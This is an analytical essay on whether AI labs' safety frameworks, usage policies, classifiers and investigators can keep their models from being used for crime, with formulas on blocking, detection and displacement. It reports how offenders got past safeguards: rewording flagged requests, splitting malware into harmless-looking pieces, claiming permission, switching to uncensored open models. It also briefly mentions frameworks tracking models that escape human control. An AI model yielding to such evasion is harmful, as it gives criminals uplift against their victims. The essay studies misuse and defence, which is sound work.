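# Whether an AI lab's own safety framework can credibly prevent its products being used for crime

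## Safety frameworks, usage policies and the claim made for them

AI labs are companies that develop advanced AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose research arm, Google DeepMind, makes Gemini. Most customers use these products to write, program or look things up, but a few use them for crime. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000.

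Criminal use means any use of an AI product to plan, carry out or profit from an offence. The labs' measures against it are usually called "safety", a word that covers four separate things: a public document about dangerous capabilities, rules for customers, technical barriers in and around the model, and a staff of investigators. A lab can be strong in one and weak in another, and outsiders can see only part of what it does.

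### The safety framework

A safety framework is a document in which an AI lab describes in advance the abilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, called thresholds. The lab tests new models for these abilities and promises extra protection for any model that has one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all work in much the same way.

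METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes an OpenAI threshold that a model reaches if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The comparison is meant to measure uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with the model than without it. Anthropic ran trials of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the company compared the help novices trying to make a bioweapon got from an unprotected version of the model with the help they got from Google search or older models, and that biosecurity experts graded the results.

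METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, proposed policies of this type in 2023, and Anthropic published the first on 19 September of that year. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* called the same approach "responsible capability scaling". Under this approach, a company sets the thresholds in advance, commits to specific protections at each, and is ready to pause if the protections are not in place. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

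Each lab writes its own framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what protection a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The group also reviews internal reports on how well the safeguards work, and OpenAI has promised to publish its findings with each major model.

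Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between September 2023 and May 2026. Since version 3.0, the company has published Risk Reports, its own estimates of the danger from the models it has released. A separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receives regular briefings and since April 2026 can request an outside review of those reports. The policy includes rules on what the company may redact before publication (Anthropic, 2026).

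For most of this history, only reputation held a lab to its framework. Perrigo pointed out in 2025 that the companies could change or drop these policies at will, and that Anthropic itself judged whether it was complying. Anthropic (2026) still called its policy a "voluntary framework" for "catastrophic risks" when it announced version 3.0 in February. That description is now legally incomplete, because California requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. OpenAI (2026) has published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice.

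### Rules for customers

A usage policy is the set of rules that a lab's users accept, including the uses it forbids, whereas a safety framework contains the lab's promises about its own conduct. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid fraud and scams, threats, weapons development, breaking into other people's systems, child sexual abuse material and "illicit activities, goods, or services", a phrase broad enough to cover most other crimes. They also forbid conduct well outside the criminal law, such as academic dishonesty. Users who break the rules may lose access, and they can appeal. OpenAI can also grant exceptions to approved partners.

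Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits anything to its products, including people who use Claude through another company's service. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates the current text to 12 November 2026 and identifies three tiers of restriction, the first of which is a set of absolute prohibitions for all users.

The labs write these policies themselves and publish them in full. OpenAI does not name who approves its policy. Revisions tend to follow events. After its first threat report, in March 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a section on attacks against computers and networks. In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and turned to monitoring for violations instead. A company that no longer vets each application beforehand depends on what it can block or notice afterwards. A usage policy gives the lab grounds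 to act against a fraudster but does not stop the fraudster from typing a request.

### Safeguards and investigators

A safeguard is any measure that blocks, limits or detects forbidden use of a model. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, distinguishes five practices. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, then train the model further, for instance to refuse certain requests. They can test it before release to help decide whether to release it and with what protection. Once it is on sale, they can monitor its use and control who gets access.

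Much of the monitoring falls to classifiers, which are separate automatic systems that read requests or answers and flag or block the forbidden ones. Anthropic published a plan in October 2024 that shows how the pieces fit together:

- Access controls adjust the protection to the kind of user, with extra vetting for partners who need looser settings.
- Fast classifiers read the request, and the answer as the model produces it, so that they can step in partway through.
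- Slower classifiers go over the conversation again, with a cheap model scanning for anything suspicious and a stronger one examining what the first picks out.
- Staff look for new jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and patch them.

The labs call this "defense in depth". Any one layer may fail, but they hope few people will get through all of them. Anthropic publishes an outline of its defenses and withholds sensitive details. Most of these layers depend on the model running on computers the lab controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, and its maker then can't monitor their conversations or close their account.

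Anthropic has a Threat Intelligence team that investigates serious cases and works with a larger Safeguards department. Automated systems help decide what Anthropic's reviewers look at. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such method in October. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction and reports whether the conversation looks harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a human should look.

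In the extortion case, Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for that type of attack and passed technical details to partners. OpenAI's investigators do similar work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led them to a sham think tank and a cluster of accounts, which they banned.

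Threat reports are a lab's published accounts of malicious users it has found and banned. The lab chooses which cases to include and keeps the underlying files. Sometimes a lab also reports a user to the police, which is called a police referral. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI did this more than 200 times between July and September 2026. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report, on preventing violence, for early 2027.

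### What the labs claim

Readers have to combine the statements below, which differ considerably in strength, to get the full claim that these four things keep a lab's products from being used for crime.

Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that its measures against misuse were "generally effective", and added that criminals continually look for ways around them. The statement introduces a report about criminals who had succeeded. Those cases don't contradict the claim, but it includes no figure, and "generally" allows for any number of exceptions.

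Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had made a narrower and firmer claim three months earlier. He told Perrigo that he did not want to call the company's safeguards against biological weapons perfect, but that "we have made it very, very difficult" to jailbreak them. Even there, he said, the company was trying to block only the most pernicious misuse. The most recent and most modest of the three statements, from October 2026, is by Zhang and colleagues, who work on Anthropic's safeguards. They open by stating that frontier models "are now being used to cause real-world harm", and argue that monitoring has to keep pace with each more capable model.

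OpenAI's strongest wording is in its framework, which states that the company does not deploy models above a "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". The promise is firm, but "sufficiently" is vague, and the company's own leadership decides what counts as sufficient. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company was already rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) presents its cases as examples of "detecting and preventing malicious uses of AI", without qualifying this as an attempt.

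In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* used similar language in a section on how to "protect against misuse and misalignment at scale" once a model is on the market. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the monitoring described there covers most internal and external uses, which leaves some uncovered. OpenAI has been more modest in its claims about violence, writing in October that effective safeguards require "solving novel problems in recognizing risk and responding appropriately".

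Google DeepMind's wording is the most guarded of the three. Version 3.0 of its framework, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, defines its thresholds as levels at which models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" if nobody takes countermeasures. This definition shows when Google would become concerned, but includes no claim about how well the countermeasures work.

### Six conditions

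A reasonable version of the labs' claim is that a person who turns to the product for help with a crime will usually fail, or will be caught early enough to matter. The labs don't promise in any of these sentences that no criminal will ever get help from a chatbot, and it would be unfair to hold them to that. The reasonable version is true only if five conditions hold.

1. Coverage. The lab's rules forbid the crime in question, and its safeguards and staff actually look for it. The thresholds in the frameworks concern very large harms, so much depends on the usage policy here.
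2. Blocking. When someone asks for help with a crime that the rules cover, the safeguards withhold enough of it that the person gains no significant uplift.
3. Detection. When blocking fails, a classifier or an investigator notices, and soon enough for the lab to do something.
4. Action. The lab acts on what it has noticed, by closing the account, repairing the safeguard or making a police referral, and the action stops the person.
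5. Keeping to the rules. The lab goes on doing all this when it is expensive, for instance when a safeguard delays a launch or annoys paying customers.

Coverage has to hold in every case. Blocking and detection are partly substitutes, but detection is worth nothing without action. A little arithmetic shows how they combine. Let $c$ be the share of would-be offenders whose crime the rules cover, $b$ the share of those whom the safeguards block, $d$ the share of the remainder whom the lab notices, and $a$ the share of those noticed whom it stops in time. If the lab stops nobody whose crime falls outside its rules, the share of offenders it stops is

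$$c\,[\,b + (1-b)\,d\,a\,].$$

In an invented example, 1,000 people want help with crimes that the rules cover. If the safeguards block 900, the lab notices half of the other 100, and it stops half of those in time, then 75 people get the help they want. The example counts people rather than requests because a person whom the model refuses can rephrase and ask again. A lab cannot simply use its detection rate across all users for $d$, because the people who get past the safeguards are probably more skilled and harder to notice than those who do not.

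The formula does not cover displacement, where a blocked offender gets the same help from another model or tool. A lab's claim about its own product can be true even if every offender it blocks succeeds elsewhere.

The sixth condition is that someone other than the lab can check the first five. The claim could be true without this, but it would not be credible. So far outsiders depend mainly on self-assessment, a lab's own judgement of whether its models and safeguards meet its rules. (Zhang and colleagues use "self-assessment" to mean Claude's judgement of a single conversation.) Even Anthropic's newer Risk Reports "still largely rely on self-reporting", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The alternative is external verification, in which a body that the lab does not control uses non-public information to check the lab's claims.

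Suppose two labs each publish a threat report on ten criminals they have banned, and each writes that its measures are generally effective. Eleven criminals used the first lab's product, and a thousand used the second's. The first lab's claim is true and the second's is badly wrong, but the reports look the same, so a reader has no more reason to believe one than the other. The second lab need not be lying, because it doesn't know about the 990 criminals it missed.

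## What counts as preventing crime

A lab that claims to prevent criminal use could mean any of three things:

- Blocking a request: the model refuses, or a classifier cuts off the answer.
- Keeping the product out of the offence: whatever the offender goes on to do, the lab's product has given no significant help with it.
- Reducing crime: fewer offences take place than would have without the safeguards.

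A practised fraudster who asks a chatbot for a text message in a bank's name and is refused might then ask for a polite payment reminder and add the bank's name himself. The lab has blocked a request, but its product has still been used in the offence. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report describes this pattern. The company's models refused openly malicious requests, so a malware developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. The fraudster might instead download an open-weight model and have it write the original message. That keeps the lab's product out of the offence, but the victims still receive the same text an hour later.

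Suppose a novice wants to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but she can't program, knows nobody who can and has never heard of open-weight models. If the chatbot refuses to help and she drops the idea, the lab has prevented the crime in every sense. If it refuses nine times and complies on the tenth, the lab can truthfully report that it blocked 90% of her requests, even though she got the ransomware.

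Few real novices depend entirely on a chatbot for help. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied discussions of AI on underground hacking forums and found that beginners got little out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts that already circulate there. A beginner whom a chatbot refuses can still get those scripts. Novices are probably more likely to have no other source of help with rarer crimes, such as making a biological weapon.

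The labs' claim is about their own products, so it seems fair to test it by whether those products are kept out of crimes. A measured block rate is narrower evidence, since it covers only how often safeguards stop the requests tested. Most other people care about reducing crime overall, which a lab only partly controls.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people each plan a crime and ask the same lab's model for help. If the help raises each plan's chance of success by 30 percentage points, a model without safeguards adds 3,000 crimes to those that would have happened anyway.

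The lab adds safeguards that stop 90% of the projects from getting useful help. The other 1,000 still get it, so the product now adds 300 crimes, 90% fewer than before.

Of the 9,000 people the safeguards stop, 20% carry on without AI. The remaining 7,200 get equally good help from another model, which adds 2,160 crimes. The total is 2,460 instead of 3,000, so the safeguards prevent 540 crimes, or 18%.

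More generally, let $b$ be the share of projects that the safeguards stop and $g$ the share of those people who give up on AI. Let $s$ be the usefulness of the substitute, from 0 for useless to 1 for just as good. The share of the added crimes that the safeguards avert is

$$b\,[\,1-(1-g)\,s\,].$$

| Projects stopped ($b$) | Give up on AI ($g$) | Usefulness of the substitute ($s$) | Crimes added by the lab's product | Crimes averted overall |
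|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | equal | 300 | 540 (18%) |
| 99% | 20% | equal | 30 | 594 (20%) |
| 90% | 50% | equal | 300 | 1,350 (45%) |
| 90% | 20% | half | 300 | 1,620 (54%) |

Going from 90% to 99% would be a large engineering achievement and would cut the crimes that involve the product by a factor of ten, but it would avert only 54 more crimes. Halving the usefulness of the substitute would triple the number averted, though the lab has little control over other people's models.

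The lab could fairly object to the figure of 18%. If its product had never existed and the same people had looked elsewhere, 8,000 of them would have found help and added 2,400 crimes. An unguarded product raises that to 3,000 and a guarded one to 2,460, increases of 600 and 60. By this measure, the safeguards remove 90% of the harm the product would otherwise add. Both percentages are correct, so anyone quoting one should state the comparison.

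The example also slightly understates the effect of safeguards, because it assumes that people who give up on AI still attempt the crime. If they abandon the crime too, the safeguards also avert the crimes they would have committed without AI. With an unaided success rate of 10%, the 1,800 people who give up would account for 720 averted crimes instead of 540.

### The displacement argument

The cybersecurity columnist Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that displacement has already made strict safeguards on the leading models futile. Capable open-weight models are free, their safeguards are weak and easy to remove, and ordinary hacking no longer needs the best model available. Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on securing computer systems rather than forcing the big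 labs to tighten their safeguards.

Researchers told the news site Axios that open-weight models were approaching the leading labs' models in hacking ability, which gives attackers more options outside monitored services (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026). *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports a direct case of displacement from logs that the security company Cisco Talos collected from offenders' computers. When a model refused one offender, he switched to an uncensored version, which complied.

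The argument is that $g$ in the formula is close to 0 and $s$ is close to 1, so the share of crimes averted is close to zero however good the safeguards are. The safeguards also hinder security researchers, whose requests often look just like criminals'.

Uren's main illustration doesn't quite support this. In it, a low-skilled hacker broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Uren writes that the hacker could now do the same with a free model on his own machine, but he never had to. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged a total of ten policy violations, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. The case is evidence of weak safeguards, but it doesn't show what he would have done if they had held.

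Switching also takes time, as Uren's own column shows in its discussion of police operations. Bumblebee, a program that criminals use to install other malware, was back five months after police disrupted it in May 2024. When police took down Rhadamanthys, another criminal tool, in November 2025, its customers had newer alternatives but had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks around them. Uren compares such police operations to mowing a lawn and thinks they're worth doing. It's not obvious why safeguards on AI models should be judged differently.

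Hughes and colleagues found this kind of friction on the forums. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks for the mainstream models were hard to find and usually worked for a week or less. The researchers describe their paper as critical and seem surprised by the result, but they conclude that safeguards add enough friction to hold back large-scale use by novices. They also write that such measures "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers".

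Biasini comes close to the opposite conclusion. In the Talos logs, offenders mostly just had to say they had permission, and when a model did push back, it made little difference. The two studies probably covered different people. Someone who gives up after a few refusals may well complain on a forum but is unlikely to leave a long log of malicious work. The forum evidence is therefore better for studying who drops out, and the Talos logs for studying what determined users can get.

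### Which models criminals use

If good substitutes were easy to find, criminals should have switched to them by now. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they still prefer the mainstream products.

Hughes and colleagues studied 97,895 forum threads about AI, started between November 2022 and December 2025, and later added threads up to July 2026. Interest in "dark AI", meaning chatbots that sellers advertise as built for crime, faded from early 2024. People who claimed to be the developers of one such product admitted that it was an ordinary open model without restrictions, and that a jailbroken ChatGPT would do as well or better. Forum members turned to jailbreaking the mainstream models. When that got harder, they shared jailbreaks for open models running offline, though those models were slower and much less useful. In January 2026 members began adopting Claude in large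 numbers, mostly for generic programming.

The security company Check Point found the same preference. In Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), forum members put the cost of a capable private model at $5,000 to $50,000, and one seller of hacking tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive". The digest also cites test results from an open-source hacking framework, in which commercial models wrote exploit code that compiled, at a cost of about three cents per vulnerability, while code from locally run models was "often broken".

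Paying somebody else for an unrestricted model can also be a poor bargain. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that analysts examined the leaked source code of a darknet "hacker AI" with more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 of whom had paid. They found an open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pretend that it had no limits. It paraphrased public articles on cybersecurity, and the advertised virus generator did not exist, so $s$ was close to zero for the paying customers.

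Rapid7, another company that sells security services, found that most underground AI services are wrappers around commercial products or adapted open-weight models. ReliaQuest, which also sells security services, reports that offenders either manipulate mainstream models or switch to uncensored open ones, and rarely build their own.

Some evidence points towards more displacement. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that 62.5% of the relevant listings on three underground forums promoted applications built on uncensored models. But its researchers found those listings by searching for the names of uncensored models, so the figure doesn't measure how popular those models are compared with ChatGPT or Claude. Flashpoint, which sells intelligence on criminal groups, holds that by the first half of 2026 offenders had the skill to run customised or jailbroken models on their own machines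 and no longer needed to ask for help or buy access on forums.

Flashpoint has a commercial interest in alarming news, but its account is hard to rule out because successful displacement would be nearly invisible. Researchers on forums see only the people who post, labs see only the accounts on their own services, and the Talos logs came from people using cloud products. All three sources will therefore tend to overcount use of the mainstream models.

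Labs sometimes catch users who are moving to another model. OpenAI banned a group of accounts that had asked ChatGPT what further phishing work they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI also linked an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Users displaced from one lab's product can therefore move to another that also has safeguards, and those safeguards may still stop them.

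How good a substitute has to be depends on the crime. The scammers in OpenAI's report mainly wanted translations, messages and social media posts. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of a dark-web fraud forum, found that discussion of AI was concentrated in the preparatory stages of fraud. Only 8 of more than 1,000 AI-related events belonged to the stages where fraudsters carry out the scheme and take the money. A modest open model can probably handle much of the preparatory work, so $s$ may be close to 1 for experienced fraudsters.

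OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the hackers it banned any capability they couldn't get from public resources. That doesn't rule out uplift, which is about how often criminals succeed. A criminal who can suddenly send fluent messages in Japanese may well succeed more often, even though that ability already existed elsewhere.

For difficult hacking, however, the most capable models are closed. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months on an index by the research group Epoch AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a model whose weights came out in November matched a closed model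 from June on three simulated networks.

Neither of those models completed the institute's hardest simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two closed models solved a network that was AISI's hardest as of 1 December. They solved it in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off for the test. The safeguards on models like these withhold a capability that criminals can't yet get from a model they can download.

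That protection is temporary. If the gap between closed and open models holds, safeguards on a closed model keep a given hacking ability out of general circulation for about half a year. Once an open model has the ability, nobody can recall its weights. The delay is useful if defenders use it to repair their systems. Safeguards on closed models no longer provide this delay for scam messages, which older open models could already write.

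A lab may also be responsible for its own product whatever happens elsewhere. A pharmacist who refuses to sell poison to a man planning a murder does the right thing even if the man could buy it at another pharmacy. The displacement argument can also leave preventable crime unprevented if every lab accepts it. Suppose only two models exist, equally good and both without safeguards. Each lab can truthfully say that safeguarding its own model would prevent almost no crime, because offenders would use the other. If both labs added safeguards, they could prevent nearly all of the crime that the models add.

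The labs have written the point about rivals into their rules. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) quotes clauses from the frameworks in force in August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones, and Google DeepMind wrote that its own measures might depend on what others did. OpenAI added conditions, including a public admission and a promise to stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's reason was that its own contribution to the risk "would be small", which corresponds to the difference between 3,000 crimes and 600 in the worked example.

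### What a safety case would have to show

A lab could support its claim that its safeguards work by writing a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case for misuse argues either that the model isn't capable of helping with the crime, or that it is capable but the safeguards prevent criminals from getting that help.

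Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the second kind for an imaginary developer. The main claim is that the guarded assistant does not raise the expected harm from some class of large-scale risks above a fixed threshold. It rests on three others:

1. The assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
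2. As long as the developer keeps the safeguards and follows its procedures, the risk along that route stays below the threshold.
3. The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the product is available.

Most of the effort goes into supporting the second claim. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice on this route would need to ask. A red team, people the developer pays to attack its safeguards, then tries to get answers. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). This produces a curve for each attacker, showing how many requests they got through against the hours they spent.

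Account bans would interrupt this test, so the developer doesn't enforce them. Instead, the developer tells attackers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

The paper calls for attackers who are more skilled than the novices they stand in for and have at least the same resources, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. They should earn large sums for breaking through the safeguards and own no shares in the company.

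The next step is to turn hours into harm, which the paper does with an "uplift model". In any scenario $A$, the risk is

$$R(A)=a\,D\int_0^\infty p_A(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

Here $a$ is the expected number of attempts, $D$ the expected damage from a success, and $p_A(t)$ the chance that someone who invests time $t$ succeeds. The function $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to keep going. The uplift from the guarded assistant is its risk minus the risk in a world without the assistant:

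$$U=R(A_{\text{guarded}})-R(A_{\text{none}}).$$

Safeguards enter as a delay. If a novice makes $Q$ requests per day, $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days on an unguarded model. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another $E(r)$ days, which the red team's curves estimate, then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice needs 100 requests for a 30% chance of success and makes five a day. On an unguarded model, that takes 20 days. If getting around safeguards adds 80 days, reaching the same 30% chance takes 100 days, and most people will have given up by then. In this example, safeguards work by delaying offenders for longer than most will keep trying, so the safeguards don't have to be unbreakable.

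The calculation has six assumptions:

1. No novice succeeds in less than two weeks.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, and simply spend longer on them.
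6. They aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose its figures so that any error overstates the risk. This may be hardest for the second assumption, because a capable assistant could tempt people to attempt crimes they otherwise wouldn't have.

The developer also has to withhold the assistant unless the estimated risk is below the threshold, keep testing it after release, and correct a dangerous deployment within a month, by restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is quick enough, the paper simulates a jailbreak that suddenly appears and defeats every safeguard at once. With the paper's example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold.

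This model barely accounts for displacement, because its fifth assumption is that a novice who is refused keeps trying the same assistant. Rival AI models affect the result only if the experts include them in the world without the assistant. If they do, a new open-weight model makes that world more dangerous and shrinks the lab's own uplift, even if the lab's safeguards have not improved. In the 10,000-project example, the guarded product adds 60 crimes if other models exist and 300 if none do. A safety case would have to state which world it uses. Even then, it would show only how much crime the product adds, not how much the safeguards avert.

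It would also leave out experienced fraudsters. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks' work. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few requests can do serious harm, when there are many ways to do the harm, or when it happens faster than the developer can respond. Online fraud often has all three features. A scammer may need only one translated message and can choose from hundreds of pretexts.

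Even for biological weapons, where the method fits best, the labs' published arguments were incomplete in 2025. Stein-Perlman judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had outlined their safeguards reasonably well and given decent evidence that they were robust, but had not made a full safety case. Google DeepMind's report on its model contained almost no information about the safeguards.

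## Which crimes the frameworks cover

The labs' safety frameworks cover biological weapons better than any other crime, and they omit most other crimes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve companies against 65 criteria, defines such a framework as a policy on catastrophic risks. Labs mostly address fraud, stalking, extortion, sexual images and single killings in their usage policies instead.

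This matters because usage policies, unlike frameworks, usually include no test, no threshold and no condition that a model must meet before release.

Four of the five best-known frameworks changed during 2026. Meta published its second version on 8 April, Google DeepMind published version 3.1 on 17 April, and xAI's current text took effect on 30 June. Anthropic's version 3.4 dates from 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December.

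Version 2 of OpenAI's framework is from April 2025. The company announced a rewrite in August 2026. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that its coming model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds to classify Astra.

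### How much harm counts

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, and its examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI puts numbers on its equivalent term, "severe harm": the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A gang that took $10,000 from each of its victims would need ten million victims to reach even $100 billion. (California's law on these frameworks starts much lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from one incident.)

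Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has four criteria, and a risk must meet all of them:

- Meta can trace a plausible path to the outcome and simulate it in a test.
- The harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI.
- The damage would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

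Most ordinary crime fails at least two of these criteria. Stalking, for example, can cause its victim terrible suffering, but the harm is not large in scale, and stalking existed long before chatbots. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms also fail the criteria, for instance because they unfold gradually, and leaves those to its "other safety and integrity processes".

| Lab | Framework in force | Areas that involve criminal users | Harm that counts |
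|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | The most severe harms, such as existential threats |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025, under revision | Chemical and biological weapons; hacking | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; manipulation | "Severe" harm |
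| Meta | Version 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; hacking; large-scale fraud | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm |
| xAI | June 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; manipulation | "Significant or severe" harm |

All five labs also track dangers from the AI systems themselves, such as a model that escapes human control or speeds up AI research. Two of Anthropic's four thresholds cover these dangers, so only two cover people misusing the product.

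### Weapons

Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons covers models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Its higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists who can do the work.

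For the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections, which include classifiers, vetting for users who need an exemption, and payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks. The company expects these measures to keep individuals and small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

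Meta is unusual in publishing a pass mark. For example, it would accept a model for external release if the model refused or safely answered at least 80% of the biology questions in a test, or 40% when testers used typical jailbreaks. That is a low standard, since a model could meet it and still give unsafe answers to as many as 60% of the jailbroken requests. But outsiders can at least see the threshold, which isn't true of most of the commitments in these documents.

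xAI (2026) promises "heightened safeguards" when a user shows an intention to develop or use weapons of mass destruction. It will release a model only if it judges the risk "acceptable", and gives no figure for that. The previous version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), was supposed to set out quantitative thresholds. The current one has none.

### Hacking

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers cyberattacks, so none applies to the Claude Code extortion campaign. Anthropic covers hacking in a less well-known document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy California law. That document sorts models into tiers by their hacking ability and describes the protections.

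OpenAI has always tracked hacking in its main framework. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says this level requires stronger safeguards.

Meta describes its hacking tests in more detail. The first stage uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. Meta gives the model ten tries at each challenge. If the model succeeds on fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower and doesn't go on to the next stage.

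Ten tries make this a sensitive test. If a model has the same chance $p$ of solving any challenge on a single try, its chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1-(1-p)^{10},$$

which reaches 75% when $p$ is only about 13%. A model above that mark gets a provisional "high" rating, and Meta doesn't release it until it has gone through harder tests. In one of these, the model has to take over a simulated company network without setting off any alarms. If it succeeds, the rating stays at "high" and Meta releases the model only with safeguards that bring the risk back down to moderate.

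### Fraud and manipulation

Meta's framework is also the only one of the five to list fraud separately. It covers "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams" that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. It mentions phishing, impersonation and pig butchering, a scam in which the offender builds a relationship with the victim over weeks or months before asking for money. Meta may have included fraud because scammers look for victims on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which it owns.

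Meta still sets a high bar. It has in mind an AI system that automates much of the work of a scam centre, for example by running tens of thousands of realistic accounts or laundering the proceeds with hardly any human help. Unlike for hacking, Meta sets no pass marks. Experts are supposed to identify what currently holds scammers back, and Meta will then design a test for each obstacle that AI might remove.

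Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks come closest to covering fraud, under the heading "harmful manipulation". xAI defines this as the misuse of a highly manipulative model in ways that could reasonably result in large-scale harm. A political influence campaign or a very large scam might qualify, but the work of one con artist would not.

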